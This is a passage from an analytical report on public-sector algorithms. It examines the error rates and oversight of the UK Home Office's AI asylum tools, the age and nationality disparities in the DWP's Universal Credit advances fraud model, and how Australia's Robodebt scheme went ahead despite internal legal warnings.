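The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all asylum decision-makers by July 2025. In the inspection survey that summer, 137 respondents gave an opinion on whether the AI tools they had used made them more productive. Of these, 40% agreed and 28% disagreed. Most AI users in the survey had used the policy search tool, so its benefit was apparently less obvious in daily work than the pilot's 37-minute figure suggests. The inspectors described the tool's effectiveness and reliability as varied.

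The summarising tool followed on 27 April 2026. On 10 April, an MP had asked about the error rates of both tools, and on 20 April Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, replied with the figures from the 2024 pilot (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). His figures described the summarising tool's errors accurately, but decision-makers were about to use the tool without the screening that had kept those errors from reaching them.

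*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's replies to freedom of information requests. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that fail or raise doubts go to a second review, where 30 of the 56 examined failed, or 15% of the whole sample. If reviewers catch 80% of flawed summaries, 30 flawed summaries in every 1,000 checked would get through at a 15% failure rate, and 44 at a 22% rate.

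These results are worse than the 9% in the pilot, but the standards differ, and the later one is more lenient on omissions. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. Under the later rules, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone is not enough to fail it. The department has not published how it selected the 203 summaries, so they may not be typical.

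If the sample is roughly representative, the pilot underestimated the error rate. This counts as a miss only if a rate of 15% or 22% would have changed the decision to launch, and the Home Office has not said what rate it would have considered too high. It matters more that the screening ended. According to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article on the Electronic Immigration Network's website, the 203 summaries were about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate looks high, since only about 58,500 cases were awaiting an initial decision in October 2025. But even if the tool had written just 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked only 1% of them, compared with all of them in the pilot.

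Decision-makers can report a bad summary by writing to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were flawed, there would have been 3,000 to report. As Illingworth notes, people under-report through every voluntary channel, so the low number of reports does not prove that decision-makers overlooked the errors. They may have noticed many and carried on with the case. But the department can't use that number as evidence that the summaries are good.

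The policy search tool now gets even less attention. Norris said in a second answer in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had ended.

It is also uncertain whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. According to an Open Rights Group analysis reported by EIN, the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. A smaller backlog could explain the drop in decisions, but it does not obviously explain why they took longer. Many other things changed in the same period, so these figures can't isolate the tools' effect.

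### The Home Office's reply and the legal criticism

The Home Office says the safeguard works. Its spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information, and that nobody can use the tools in isolation (Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026)). The department also says it regularly monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks include whether they have considered every document submitted.

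That rule is a real protection if staff follow it, but they can read the evidence without comparing the summary with it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that decision-makers do not have to verify the tools' output against the source. Somebody who reads the summary first may read the transcript with that version of events in mind and skim the parts that the summary leaves out.

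Illingworth sees a contradiction between the rule and the time savings, because staff would otherwise have spent those 23 minutes on the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces reading the transcript. This is probably too strict, since a decision-maker who held the interview weeks ago may read faster after a reminder of the main points, and users in the pilot did describe the summaries as a refresher. But the Home Office did not measure whether they read faster or read less. Logging how long each page of a transcript stays open would help distinguish the two.

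In March 2026, three barristers commissioned by the Open Rights Group argued in a legal opinion that parts of this practice are probably unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises their reasoning. The law requires a decision-maker to consider all the relevant evidence, and one who relies on a summary may overlook some of it. A mistake in the summary can lead to a decision based on a material error of fact. The department may also have a duty to properly investigate the tools' accuracy and possible bias before using them on real claims.

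The barristers are particularly concerned about claimants, who do not learn that AI has summarised their interview and do not see the summary. They argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know about the summary and to see it. Showing it to them would also improve the review, because claimants know what happened to them, have every reason to look for omissions, and would often notice ones that a caseworker can't see. But it would take time, and many claimants would need a translation or a lawyer's help. The barristers wrote the opinion for a critic of the tools, and it is not a court ruling.

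Assessments of the tools exist, but outsiders can see little of them. The Home Office says it completed equality impact assessments that demonstrate compliance with equality law, but it has not published them. It has released the data protection impact assessments only in redacted form, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Neither tool has an entry in the public register of algorithmic tools. The department says that development began before the register became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. The evaluation of the pilots is therefore the only full document that outsiders can compare with the later results.

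### AI output that nobody reviews as such

A reviewer can allow for a tool's weaknesses only if they know a tool was involved. The Home Office does not permit staff to use Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but Tuckett found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. In the inspection survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers (15%) said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones for this work. Managers told inspectors that they had dealt with the cases of misuse.

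The evaluation of the pilots could hardly have covered this, since it was about two specific tools. But the department launched Copilot at about the same time as the policy search tool, and managers blamed the timing for staff's low awareness of the search tool. Decision-makers under pressure had a general writing assistant on their computers that they were not allowed to use for their main task. Some could be expected to use it anyway, and an assessment of Copilot's launch in the asylum units should have considered that.

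In July 2026, a judge considered the Home Office's refusal of a Moroccan woman who had reported child marriage, rape and years of domestic abuse. The refusal letter cited a country policy note dated July 2021 as evidence that Morocco could protect her, but the note did not exist, according to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited*. The judge suspected an AI hallucination, but it is not established which tool, if any, produced the reference. Whatever its source, a reviewer needed no expertise to catch the error. The Home Office sent the letter even though anyone who searched for the note could have found the error within minutes, and nobody had a reason to stop them from correcting it.

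## Unequal error in benefits triage and fraud scoring

Assessors hoped that officers would clear claims that a model had wrongly flagged. This review can stop a wrong referral from becoming a wrong refusal, but the claimant still has to wait for it. If a model wrongly refers some groups more often than others, those groups face more delays, even when every officer decides correctly.

### Referral rate, precision and burden

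Precision is the share of a model's referrals that prove correct, for instance because the officer finds fraud. The burden on people who did nothing wrong depends on precision and on the referral rate, the share of applications sent to an officer:

share wrongly referred = referral rate × (1 − precision).

Take two groups of 10,000 applicants, with half of each group's referrals correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
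|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 1% | 2% |
| People referred | 100 | 200 |
| Correct referrals | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong referrals | 50 | 100 |

The model needlessly delays 50 people in Group A and 100 in Group B. Precision doesn't show this difference, because a referral is as likely to be right in one group as in the other.

Whether it is unfair for a model to make more wrong referrals in one group than in another depends partly on how much fraud each group commits. Suppose 100 people in Group A and 200 in Group B are committing fraud. The model catches half of the fraud in each group, and it makes more wrong referrals in Group B because there is more fraud to find there. The developers could reduce Group B's wrong referrals to 50 by halving the group's referrals, but the model would catch only a quarter of Group B's fraud. When fraud rates differ, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the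 same precision, the same detection rate and the same burden of wrong referrals. Somebody has to choose which to equalise, and statistics alone can't settle that choice.

This defence of unequal burdens depends on a reliable estimate of fraud in each group. Officials normally know only about the fraud they found among people they checked, so a group can look riskier simply because they have checked it more.

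### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people. The first payment can take up to six weeks, so many new claimants ask for an advance, a loan that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recovers from later payments. In 2024–25, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. People who ask for one often need it for bills, so even a short delay can matter.

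Advances became a target for fraud after the department opened online applications. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. The department responded in part with a model that scores requests before payment.

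*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) pieces together the model's history from 51 freedom of information requests. The department's own staff built the model and trained it on past advance claims. It went live in May 2022. It sends high-scoring requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. The same staff also receive a random sample of low-scoring requests. They see no score and do not know whether the model produced the referral, which is a sensible precaution against automation bias.

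### What the department wrote before launch

The department assessed the model for discrimination before launch but has not published most of the results. In December 2024 an MP asked it to publish its equality impact assessment. The minister, Andrew Western, refused on the grounds that publication would make the model less effective against fraud, according to a copy of his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A data protection impact assessment covering the model is public only in heavily redacted form. The department released it after people who had requested it complained to the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection and freedom of information, but gave nothing to those who requested it and did not complain.

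The most specific early prediction comes from the department's pre-launch fairness analysis. Currie and Spring quote the National Audit Office's 2023 description of it, which mentions "some evidence of bias toward older claimants in some of the models." The auditors said some bias was to be expected because claimants over 25 receive a higher payment, so fraudsters are more likely to give an age above 25. A parliamentary report of November 2022, however, called the department's results on protected groups inconclusive.

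The department's 2021–22 annual report was the first to mention the model, explaining that it used past fraud cases to predict future ones. The department repeated its fairness analysis after the launch, and in 2024 it released a redacted version dated February of that year. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that officials had expected referrals to differ by age, particularly from 25 upwards, and by disability, because both are linked to higher payments. Currie and Spring write that the department also found bias by marital status and nationality. The redactions hid which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly and whether disabled people fared better or worse than others.

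Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning." The department then promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. It published the analysis in July 2025, more than three years after launch.

### The fairness analysis of July 2025

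DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025, with one randomly chosen request for each claimant who made several. Analysts calculated how likely the model was to refer each group, and how likely those referrals were to be correct, meaning that an officer refused the advance. They divided each figure by the largest group's, so a ratio of 1 means equality. They called a difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

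The last column below was calculated for this report from the department's figures in the other two, assuming that 20% of the comparison group's referrals are correct. That figure is plausible for reasons explained further on.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral | Wrong referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
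| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 59 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The result for nationality is similar to the example of Groups A and B. The model was more than twice as likely to refer non-UK nationals, and its referrals were about equally precise for both groups (0.97 is not statistically significantly different from 1). Non-UK nationals therefore had more than twice the risk of a needless check. This holds whatever the true precision is, because if it is equal for both groups, it cancels out when they are compared.

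The model referred people aged 45 and over more often than 35- to 44-year-olds, and those referrals were wrong more often. DWP used the 35-to-44 group as the baseline for comparing all other ages, although Trendall describes the weaker results as starting at 35. DWP concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect."

The figure of 49 for people aged 66 and over is very high, but it covers only 0.1% of the requests. People of that age can normally get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit. The department is right to advise caution, but the difference was statistically significant, and referrals must have been fairly routine for people in this small group.

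### Weaknesses in the department's test of fairness

The department regards a result as good if the two measures move in the same direction. If the model refers a group more often and is also correct more often, the higher referral rate presumably reflects more fraud in that group. The department applied this test to couples and to people who had reported an illness, and was satisfied with both results.

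But the size of a disparity matters as well as its direction. The model was 17% less likely to refer couples than single claimants, but its referrals of couples were 76% less likely to be correct. If one in five referrals of single claimants were correct, only about one in 20 referrals of couples would be. The model apparently refers far too many couples for the amount of fraud it finds among them, yet this counts as a success under the department's test because both ratios of couples to single claimants are below 1.

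The test also doesn't measure the burden on honest applicants. The department was content with the results for people under 25 because it referred them more often and more accurately. But under the assumption used in the table, they were about 60% more likely than people aged 35 to 44 to face a needless check. They would stop being more likely to face one only if about two-thirds or more of the older group's referrals were correct, which is very unlikely.

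The department also cannot confirm that the model was "correct", because it has no independent record of who committed fraud, only of whom its officers refused. If a recent immigrant finds it harder to produce a document that satisfies the officer and is mistakenly refused, the model is counted as correct. Equal precision across groups could therefore hide unequal treatment in the officers' decisions. A fresh review of some refusals by people who do not know the original decision would help show whether this is happening.

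The published results also cast doubt on the early explanation for bias by age. If fraudsters pretend to be over 25, the model should refer people just above that age more often than people below it. But in 2024–25, people aged 16 to 24 had a higher referral rate than either of the next two age groups. Referrals of older claimants should also prove correct more often, and they did for people aged 25 to 34, but not for anyone over 44. The department may have changed the model in the meantime, or fraudsters may have changed their habits. Still, the explanation had made the disparity seem harmless, so it needed testing, and the data to test it came from using the model.

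It is harder to say whether the assessors missed the disparities. They named age before launch, so they missed that disparity only if they greatly understimated its size, which we can't check because they published no number. They published no prediction for nationality. The unpublished equality assessment may have contained an accurate one, or none.

### How many people the model wrongly refers

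The department has published neither the overall referral rate nor the overall precision, but its other figures make rough limits possible.

If the referral rate for people aged 66 and over was 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, the younger group's rate was at most 2.03% (100 ÷ 49.24), because no rate can exceed 100%. Because 35- to 44-year-olds were the largest age group and the other relative rates are known, the overall rate must have been below 4%. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, so it makes fewer than 40,000 referrals a year.

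Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee that officers had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests in three years, or about 2,300 a year (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). At least 6% of referrals (2,300 out of 40,000) were therefore correct.

Officers confirm fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's referrals as in a random sample of requests. The department estimates that fraud and error make up no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion in advances, or 7.5%. If the share of requests that are fraudulent is similar to this share of the money, roughly 22% of the model's referrals at most are fraudulent (2.9 × 7.5%).

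Between 6% and 22% of referrals would then be correct, which leaves roughly 8,000 to 38,000 wrong referrals a year. The lower number is less certain because the £60 million covers advances the department has paid, not requests that other controls stopped, and because a share of the money isn't the same as a share of the requests. Even so, most of the people the model refers have probably done nothing wrong.

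Judging by the same figures, the model probably misses most fraud. A model that is 2.9 times as good as chance and refers 4% of requests finds about 12% of the fraud (2.9 × 4%). If it refers 1%, it finds about 3%. The department could replace these estimates with the actual numbers immediately, since it must have had them to calculate the ratios.

### The savings and the department's defence

Rejecting the 7,000 requests saved less than £5.0 million in three years, according to Schofield. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*, reporting on a National Audit Office study, puts the savings at £4.4 million since 2022. That is about £1.5 million a year, and the department has not published what the model costs.

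The department argues that the model's indirect effect is larger. Estimated fraud in advances fell to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22, and to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. The department's fairness assessment credits the model with contributing to this decline, and Schofield wrote that improvements to the controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud than the model stopped directly. This is possible, since people who expect a check may not attempt fraud. But the model went live after the 2021–22 year had ended, so it cannot explain the first part of the fall. The two ranges also overlap, and Schofield acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances precisely.

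Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that savings this small raise questions about proportionality. The department had justified the model partly by the scale of fraud, but the model has directly stopped only a small part of it.

The department replies that it has to do something about fraud and that the alternatives are worse. Demanding full evidence from everyone before paying an advance would slow down every honest claimant. Random checks would have to cover 2.9 times as many people to find the same number of frauds, which would be worse for nearly everybody. Even non-UK nationals, who are 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, would be checked more often, because their rate would rise from at most 2.27 times the current average to 2.9 times that average. The same is true of people aged 55 to 65, but not of those over 65.

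This is the best argument for the model, and critics rarely address it. But it assumes that the department must find those 2,300 frauds a year. If the department could give up £1.5 million a year, or save the money through a control that doesn't single anyone out, the comparison with random checks would no longer matter.

The department also maintains that a referral does little harm. An officer always makes the decision, and someone who is refused can ask again and does not automatically lose their Universal Credit claim. When an officer approves a referred request, the median delay is one day, the same as for requests flagged by other fraud controls. The median does not show how long the slowest cases take, which matters more to a claimant with no money for food. It also leaves out anyone an officer refused by mistake.

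Given these safeguards, the department reported "minimal concerns of discrimination" and decided to keep using the model while retraining it. That judgement rests mainly on how little a referral burdens the claimant. If it also means that the model's errors are spread evenly, it is hard to reconcile with the table.

### What has happened since July 2025

To reduce the disparities by age and nationality, the department promised to retrain the model and then repeat its analysis. In April 2026, Trendall reported that details of the changes would appear that year in an "effectiveness assessment". Schofield's office wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about this assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the letter on 3 September, according to the listing for DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

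In October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had been correct, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contains none of these figures. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation." This is consistent with how the advances model works, because it sends requests to an officer who decides on payment, not to a fraud investigator. But the answer gives little indication that a model had been sorting requests by fraud risk for more than four years.

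The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who can stay in the UK under the Brexit withdrawal agreements, has also looked into the model. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says it visited the department, saw classified material and was assured that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. It closed its inquiry in August 2026 and concluded that the citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage.

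That assurance is narrower than the fairness analysis. A model that never receives a person's nationality can still refer foreigners more often if it uses characteristics that are more common among them, such as a recent change of address or a short work history. These examples are hypothetical because the department keeps the real risk factors secret. The referral rate is what matters to the applicant, and it was 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals as a whole. The figure for the European citizens whom the IMA protects could be lower, but nobody has published it.

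The department is extending the approach. According to Currie and Spring, by 2025 it had piloted at least four other models, which look for undeclared partners, earnings from self-employment, errors in housing costs and undeclared savings. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision. These reviews concern someone's regular income rather than a loan, so the department cannot assume that a wrong referral would be as harmless as a one-day delay.

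### Missing demographic data

UK equality law protects nine characteristics, including age, sex, race, disability and religion. The department tested the model only for age, which it could calculate from the date of birth on the application. For the others, it relies on an optional questionnaire, and it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Among the people the model referred, the share who had done so was below 70%.

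The analysis includes nationality, couple status and reported illness because the department already held that data, with a warning that they cannot stand in for protected characteristics. For instance, many couples who claim together are unmarried, and an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability. A low referral rate for people who report an illness is therefore not evidence that the model treats disabled people well.

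Caution about incomplete answers is justified. Suppose the model refers 1,000 people, 600 of whom state their ethnicity, and 120 of those 600 (20%) belong to a particular minority. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 400 who did not answer belong to that minority, to 52%, if all of them do. These are extremes, but people who distrust the department may well be both less likely to answer and more likely to belong to certain minorities, so the 20% could be badly wrong.

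A threshold of 70% doesn't remove the problem. With 700 answers and the same 20%, the true share could still be anywhere from 14% to 44%. An analysis with fewer answers can still be useful if the analysts publish the possible range along with the result, because a very large disparity might be visible even at the favourable end of that range.

Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, argued that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while treating this as an excuse. That is somewhat unfair, since the department did not choose how many people would answer its questions. But it knew before launch that the questions were optional, and it could have looked for another way, such as paying an independent survey company to contact a random sample of applicants, both referred and not referred, and return only totals. A few thousand answers would be enough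 to detect a disparity as large as the one for nationality, if most people replied.

The department also could not examine how protected characteristics interact, because it had data on only one. Non-UK nationals may tend to be of different ages from UK nationals, in which case part of the difference by nationality could be a difference by age, or the reverse. A model might also treat women and non-UK nationals fairly on average but refer foreign women too often.

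### Why a test on past data can fail on new applicants

Developers usually test a fraud model before launch by having it score old cases held out of its training and comparing the scores with what officers found. They can also compare the results for different groups. A model can pass such a test and still treat new applicants unequally.

The old cases are rarely a fair sample, because officers record fraud only where they have looked for it. For example, two groups of 10,000 people might each have a fraud rate of 2%. If officers checked 1,000 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second, perhaps because of a rumour about organised fraud, they might find 20 frauds in the first and 40 in the second. If the developers then treat everyone unchecked as honest, the second group will appear to have twice as much fraud, and the model will learn to refer its members more often.

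Testing the model on held-back cases will not reveal the mistake, because those cases come from the same records. Precision won't reveal it either, because officers found fraud in 2% of their checks in both groups, so the second group's extra checks look as productive as the first group's. The near-equal precision for UK and non-UK nationals could therefore mean either that there is more fraud in requests made under a foreign nationality or that the model is reproducing a past pattern of checking them more.

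The department's sample of low-scoring requests is valuable because random checks can show whether a difference in referral rates between two groups reflects a real difference in fraud. If officers find the same rate of fraud among randomly chosen people in both groups, there is no good reason for the model to refer one group more than the other. The department uses this sample to calculate how much better the model is than chance and to look for fraud the model misses. It has not published the results by nationality or age.

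The applicants can also change after the training data end. The model went live in May 2022, soon after the pandemic had interrupted face-to-face checks, and the department suspected a great deal of fraud in that period. A model trained largely on those years would have learned what fraud looked like when nobody met the applicants. The department has not said which years it used. It later moved people from tax credits to Universal Credit, including some who were over 65. A model trained on data from few such people has little basis for scoring them, and may treat an unusual age or combination of answers as suspicious. This would fit the unusual figure for the oldest group, although the department has not confirmed it. Fraudsters also change their methods once they notice which requests get through.

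Small groups are a problem even if nothing changes. People aged 66 and over made up 0.1% of the requests in the department's analysis. In a test with 20,000 old cases, there would be about 20 of them. Suppose the model wrongly refers one in ten people of that age. The chance that the test contains no wrong referral at all is

0.9²⁰ = 12%.

Developers would then have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing a perfect result for a group with a serious problem. With 200 people instead of 20, that chance is almost zero. The group's errors would hardly affect overall accuracy in either case, because the group is so small. Developers could add more past cases from rare groups to the test if they know which groups to look for and have recorded who belongs to them.

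Correcting one disparity can create another. If the department retrains its model to refer fewer non-UK nationals but keeps the total number of referrals the same, the model must refer more UK nationals, and the additional referrals may fall mostly on one subgroup of them. Analysts will notice only if they measure that subgroup. After retraining, they therefore need to repeat the analysis for every group on which they have data, not just the groups whose results prompted the change.

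Before relying on any version of the model, a department can run it silently for a few months, scoring new requests without officers acting on the scores. Officers check a random sample from the whole range of scores, with extra requests from small groups, and compare their findings with the model's scores. The checks take staff time and delay some honest people, but they test the model on current applicants, including those it would have let through.

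## Failures known before launch and not acted on

A department can run every test described so far and still put a harmful system into use if nobody acts on the results. This is a failure of decision-making rather than testing. In these cases, someone in government identified the fault in writing, before the harm began or early enough to prevent much of it, and those in charge carried on.

Better forecasting would not prevent failures in cases where assessors found a fault and their managers went ahead anyway. Those managers already had a correct assessment and needed a reason to respond to it.

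A memo proves only what its author knew. To show that a warning was ignored, one also has to show that it reached someone who could have acted on it, which official inquiries have spent years trying to establish.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

An Australian scheme known as Robodebt began in 2015 and demanded money back from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Its software, which did not use machine learning, compared reported incomes with tax office figures and produced false debts through a simple division.

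Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a longer period, often a whole year. The software used income averaging, which officials also called "smoothing": it spread the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income in each.

Suppose a benefit is worth A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker stays on one employer's books all year. She earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and claims nothing. In the other 13 she gets no shifts, correctly reports no income and receives the full A$500. Averaging gives a different picture:

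- Averaged income: (13 × 2,000) ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Benefit due at that income: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50
- Supposed overpayment: (500 − 50) × 13 = A$5,850

She owed nothing and could prove it with payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might need payslips from several years earlier. If she did not disprove the figure, the department demanded the money.

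The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that Australian agencies had used averaging for more than 30 years, but as a last resort, after experienced officers had asked the employer and the recipient for details. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, could review about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases a year this way. It had 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three tax years, which would have taken nearly 29 years to review at that pace. Automation would clear them by making averaging the default and leaving recipients to correct the result.

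### What Australian officials wrote before the launch

Human Services designed the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose investigation traces the exchanges between the two departments almost hour by hour.

| Date | Who knew or wrote what |
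|---|---|
| July 2014 | A Human Services lawyer has concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggests telling people only of a "possible debt" |
| 7 November 2014 | A Social Services policy adviser writes that averaging does not accord with the law and that debts could be wrong |
| December 2014 | A Human Services paper records that averaging increases debts by 13% |
| 18 December 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advises that averaged debts may not be consistent with the law |
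| 20 January 2015 | Social Services sends its objections to Human Services |
| 20 February 2015 | Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, signs a brief that mentions a need for new legislation |
| 25 March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme from a paper that mentions neither averaging nor new legislation |

In his advice of 7 November, David Mason wrote that some debts would be too high, that the department could not let such debts "reach a tribunal", and that the process could discourage people from appealing. He could not see how an official could validly decide the amount of a debt in this way.

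Human Services also had an analysis in which averaging produced an overpayment in 94% of the cases from 2010–11. Averaging creates false debts, so only payslips could show how many of these overpayments were real, though someone looking for savings could take the figure as proof that nearly everyone owed money. The 13% increase is also an average and can hide much larger errors in individual cases. Ten people with correct debts of A$1,000 each and an eleventh with a false debt of A$1,300 would produce the same figure.

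Social Services was slow to pass on its doubts. Two of its officials later testified that when they heard the idea in October 2014, they found it laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear. Neither told Human Services. The legal advice of 18 December was one cautious sentence, and nobody sent it to Human Services before Christmas.

By late January, however, Human Services could not have misunderstood the objection. The covering email of 20 January said that Social Services felt "particularly strongly" about the measure, and the departments discussed it by telephone two days later. Andrew Whitecross, a manager at Social Services, testified that he had explained why averaging could not prove an overpayment in a particular fortnight without further information. By his account, Mark Withnell, the responsible manager at Human Services, did not dispute this, but replied that the department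 lacked the staff to collect the information and would not reach its estimated savings of A$1.2 billion if it left out the weaker cases. Correcting the fault would therefore have meant giving up part of the promised savings.

On the same afternoon, a Human Services official drafted a question to the department's lawyers about whether anything prevented averaging. Her director told her to "just hold on this", because he thought they were "very safe". According to SBS, the department sought legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

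### How the warning faded on its way to Cabinet

| Document | Averaging | New legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft brief for Marise Payne, minister for human services, January 2015 | Described as "income smoothing" | Possibly needed |
| Brief that Morrison signed in February | Not named | Needed, according to Social Services |
| Paper for the Cabinet committee, March | No change in how income is assessed | Not needed |

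The mention of averaging disappeared before the mention of new legislation did. Payne's notes of a call with Human Services on 2 February include the question of what the department could do without legislating. Morrison's brief was firmer on page 10 about the need for legislation than the January draft, but according to page 2, the department could do the work under existing arrangements and new laws would merely strengthen it. A minister who read both pages could have thought that legislation was an optional improvement, not something needed to fix a legal problem.

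The decisive change came on 27 February, when Withnell told two Social Services managers that the revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had his staff delete the explanation of averaging from the Cabinet paper and insert a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed". A Social Services lawyer still advised on 4 March that the package clearly needed some legislation, and a manager there told Human Services the next day that this had to be in the paper. Human Services did not add it.

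On 6 March, the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal office, returned the paper with advice that no legislation was needed to authorise the spending. Whether the department may calculate a debt by averaging is a separate question, but a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison was told of the legal problem and did nothing to ensure that the departments prepared the new laws. The anti-corruption commission, which had to apply a narrower test, found that he had not acted corruptly.

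### What the pilot could and could not show

Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, says the pilot began in early 2015 and the program then went through several versions under different names. The Australian law journal LSJ reports that the program grew from a limited release to 20,000 notices a week.

A pilot of this kind can test whether letters arrive, whether people manage to use the website and how many debts the system raises. These results would not reveal the fault, because the total includes false debts as well as real ones, and a person who does not reply looks the same as one who has no objection. To measure the error, the department would have had to collect payslips for a sample of recipients and recalculate each fortnight by hand, which was the work the scheme was meant to avoid. More testing would also not have made averaging lawful.

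By the end of 2016, recipients and journalists were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of the debts. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The scheme resumed in April, when the Ombudsman concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the Royal Commission, Wilson did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January, and when Social Services later handed it over, the department wrongly said the advice concerned a different proposal.

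InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that in March 2019 a government solicitor advised Human Services that the practice was probably unlawful. Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman, had challenged her debt in the Federal Court, but the department avoided a ruling by dropping its A$40,000 claim against her. The scheme continued for months. In September the Solicitor-General advised that parts of it did not comply with the law, and the government later cancelled the averaged debts and repaid the money.

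The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and the government repeated those words in its response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The anti-corruption investigators found corrupt conduct by two of the six people referred, Withnell and Wilson. They did not refer either for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

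Officials had foreseen most of what went wrong with the debts: wrong amounts, an unlawful method, discouraged appeals and exaggerated savings. But the early objections that the investigators quote concern law, policy and the departments' reputation, and hardly address what it would be like to receive a false demand for thousands of dollars. Nobody estimated how many people would get one. A better forecast might have filled these gaps, but the objections officials had already written down were reason enough to stop.

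### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

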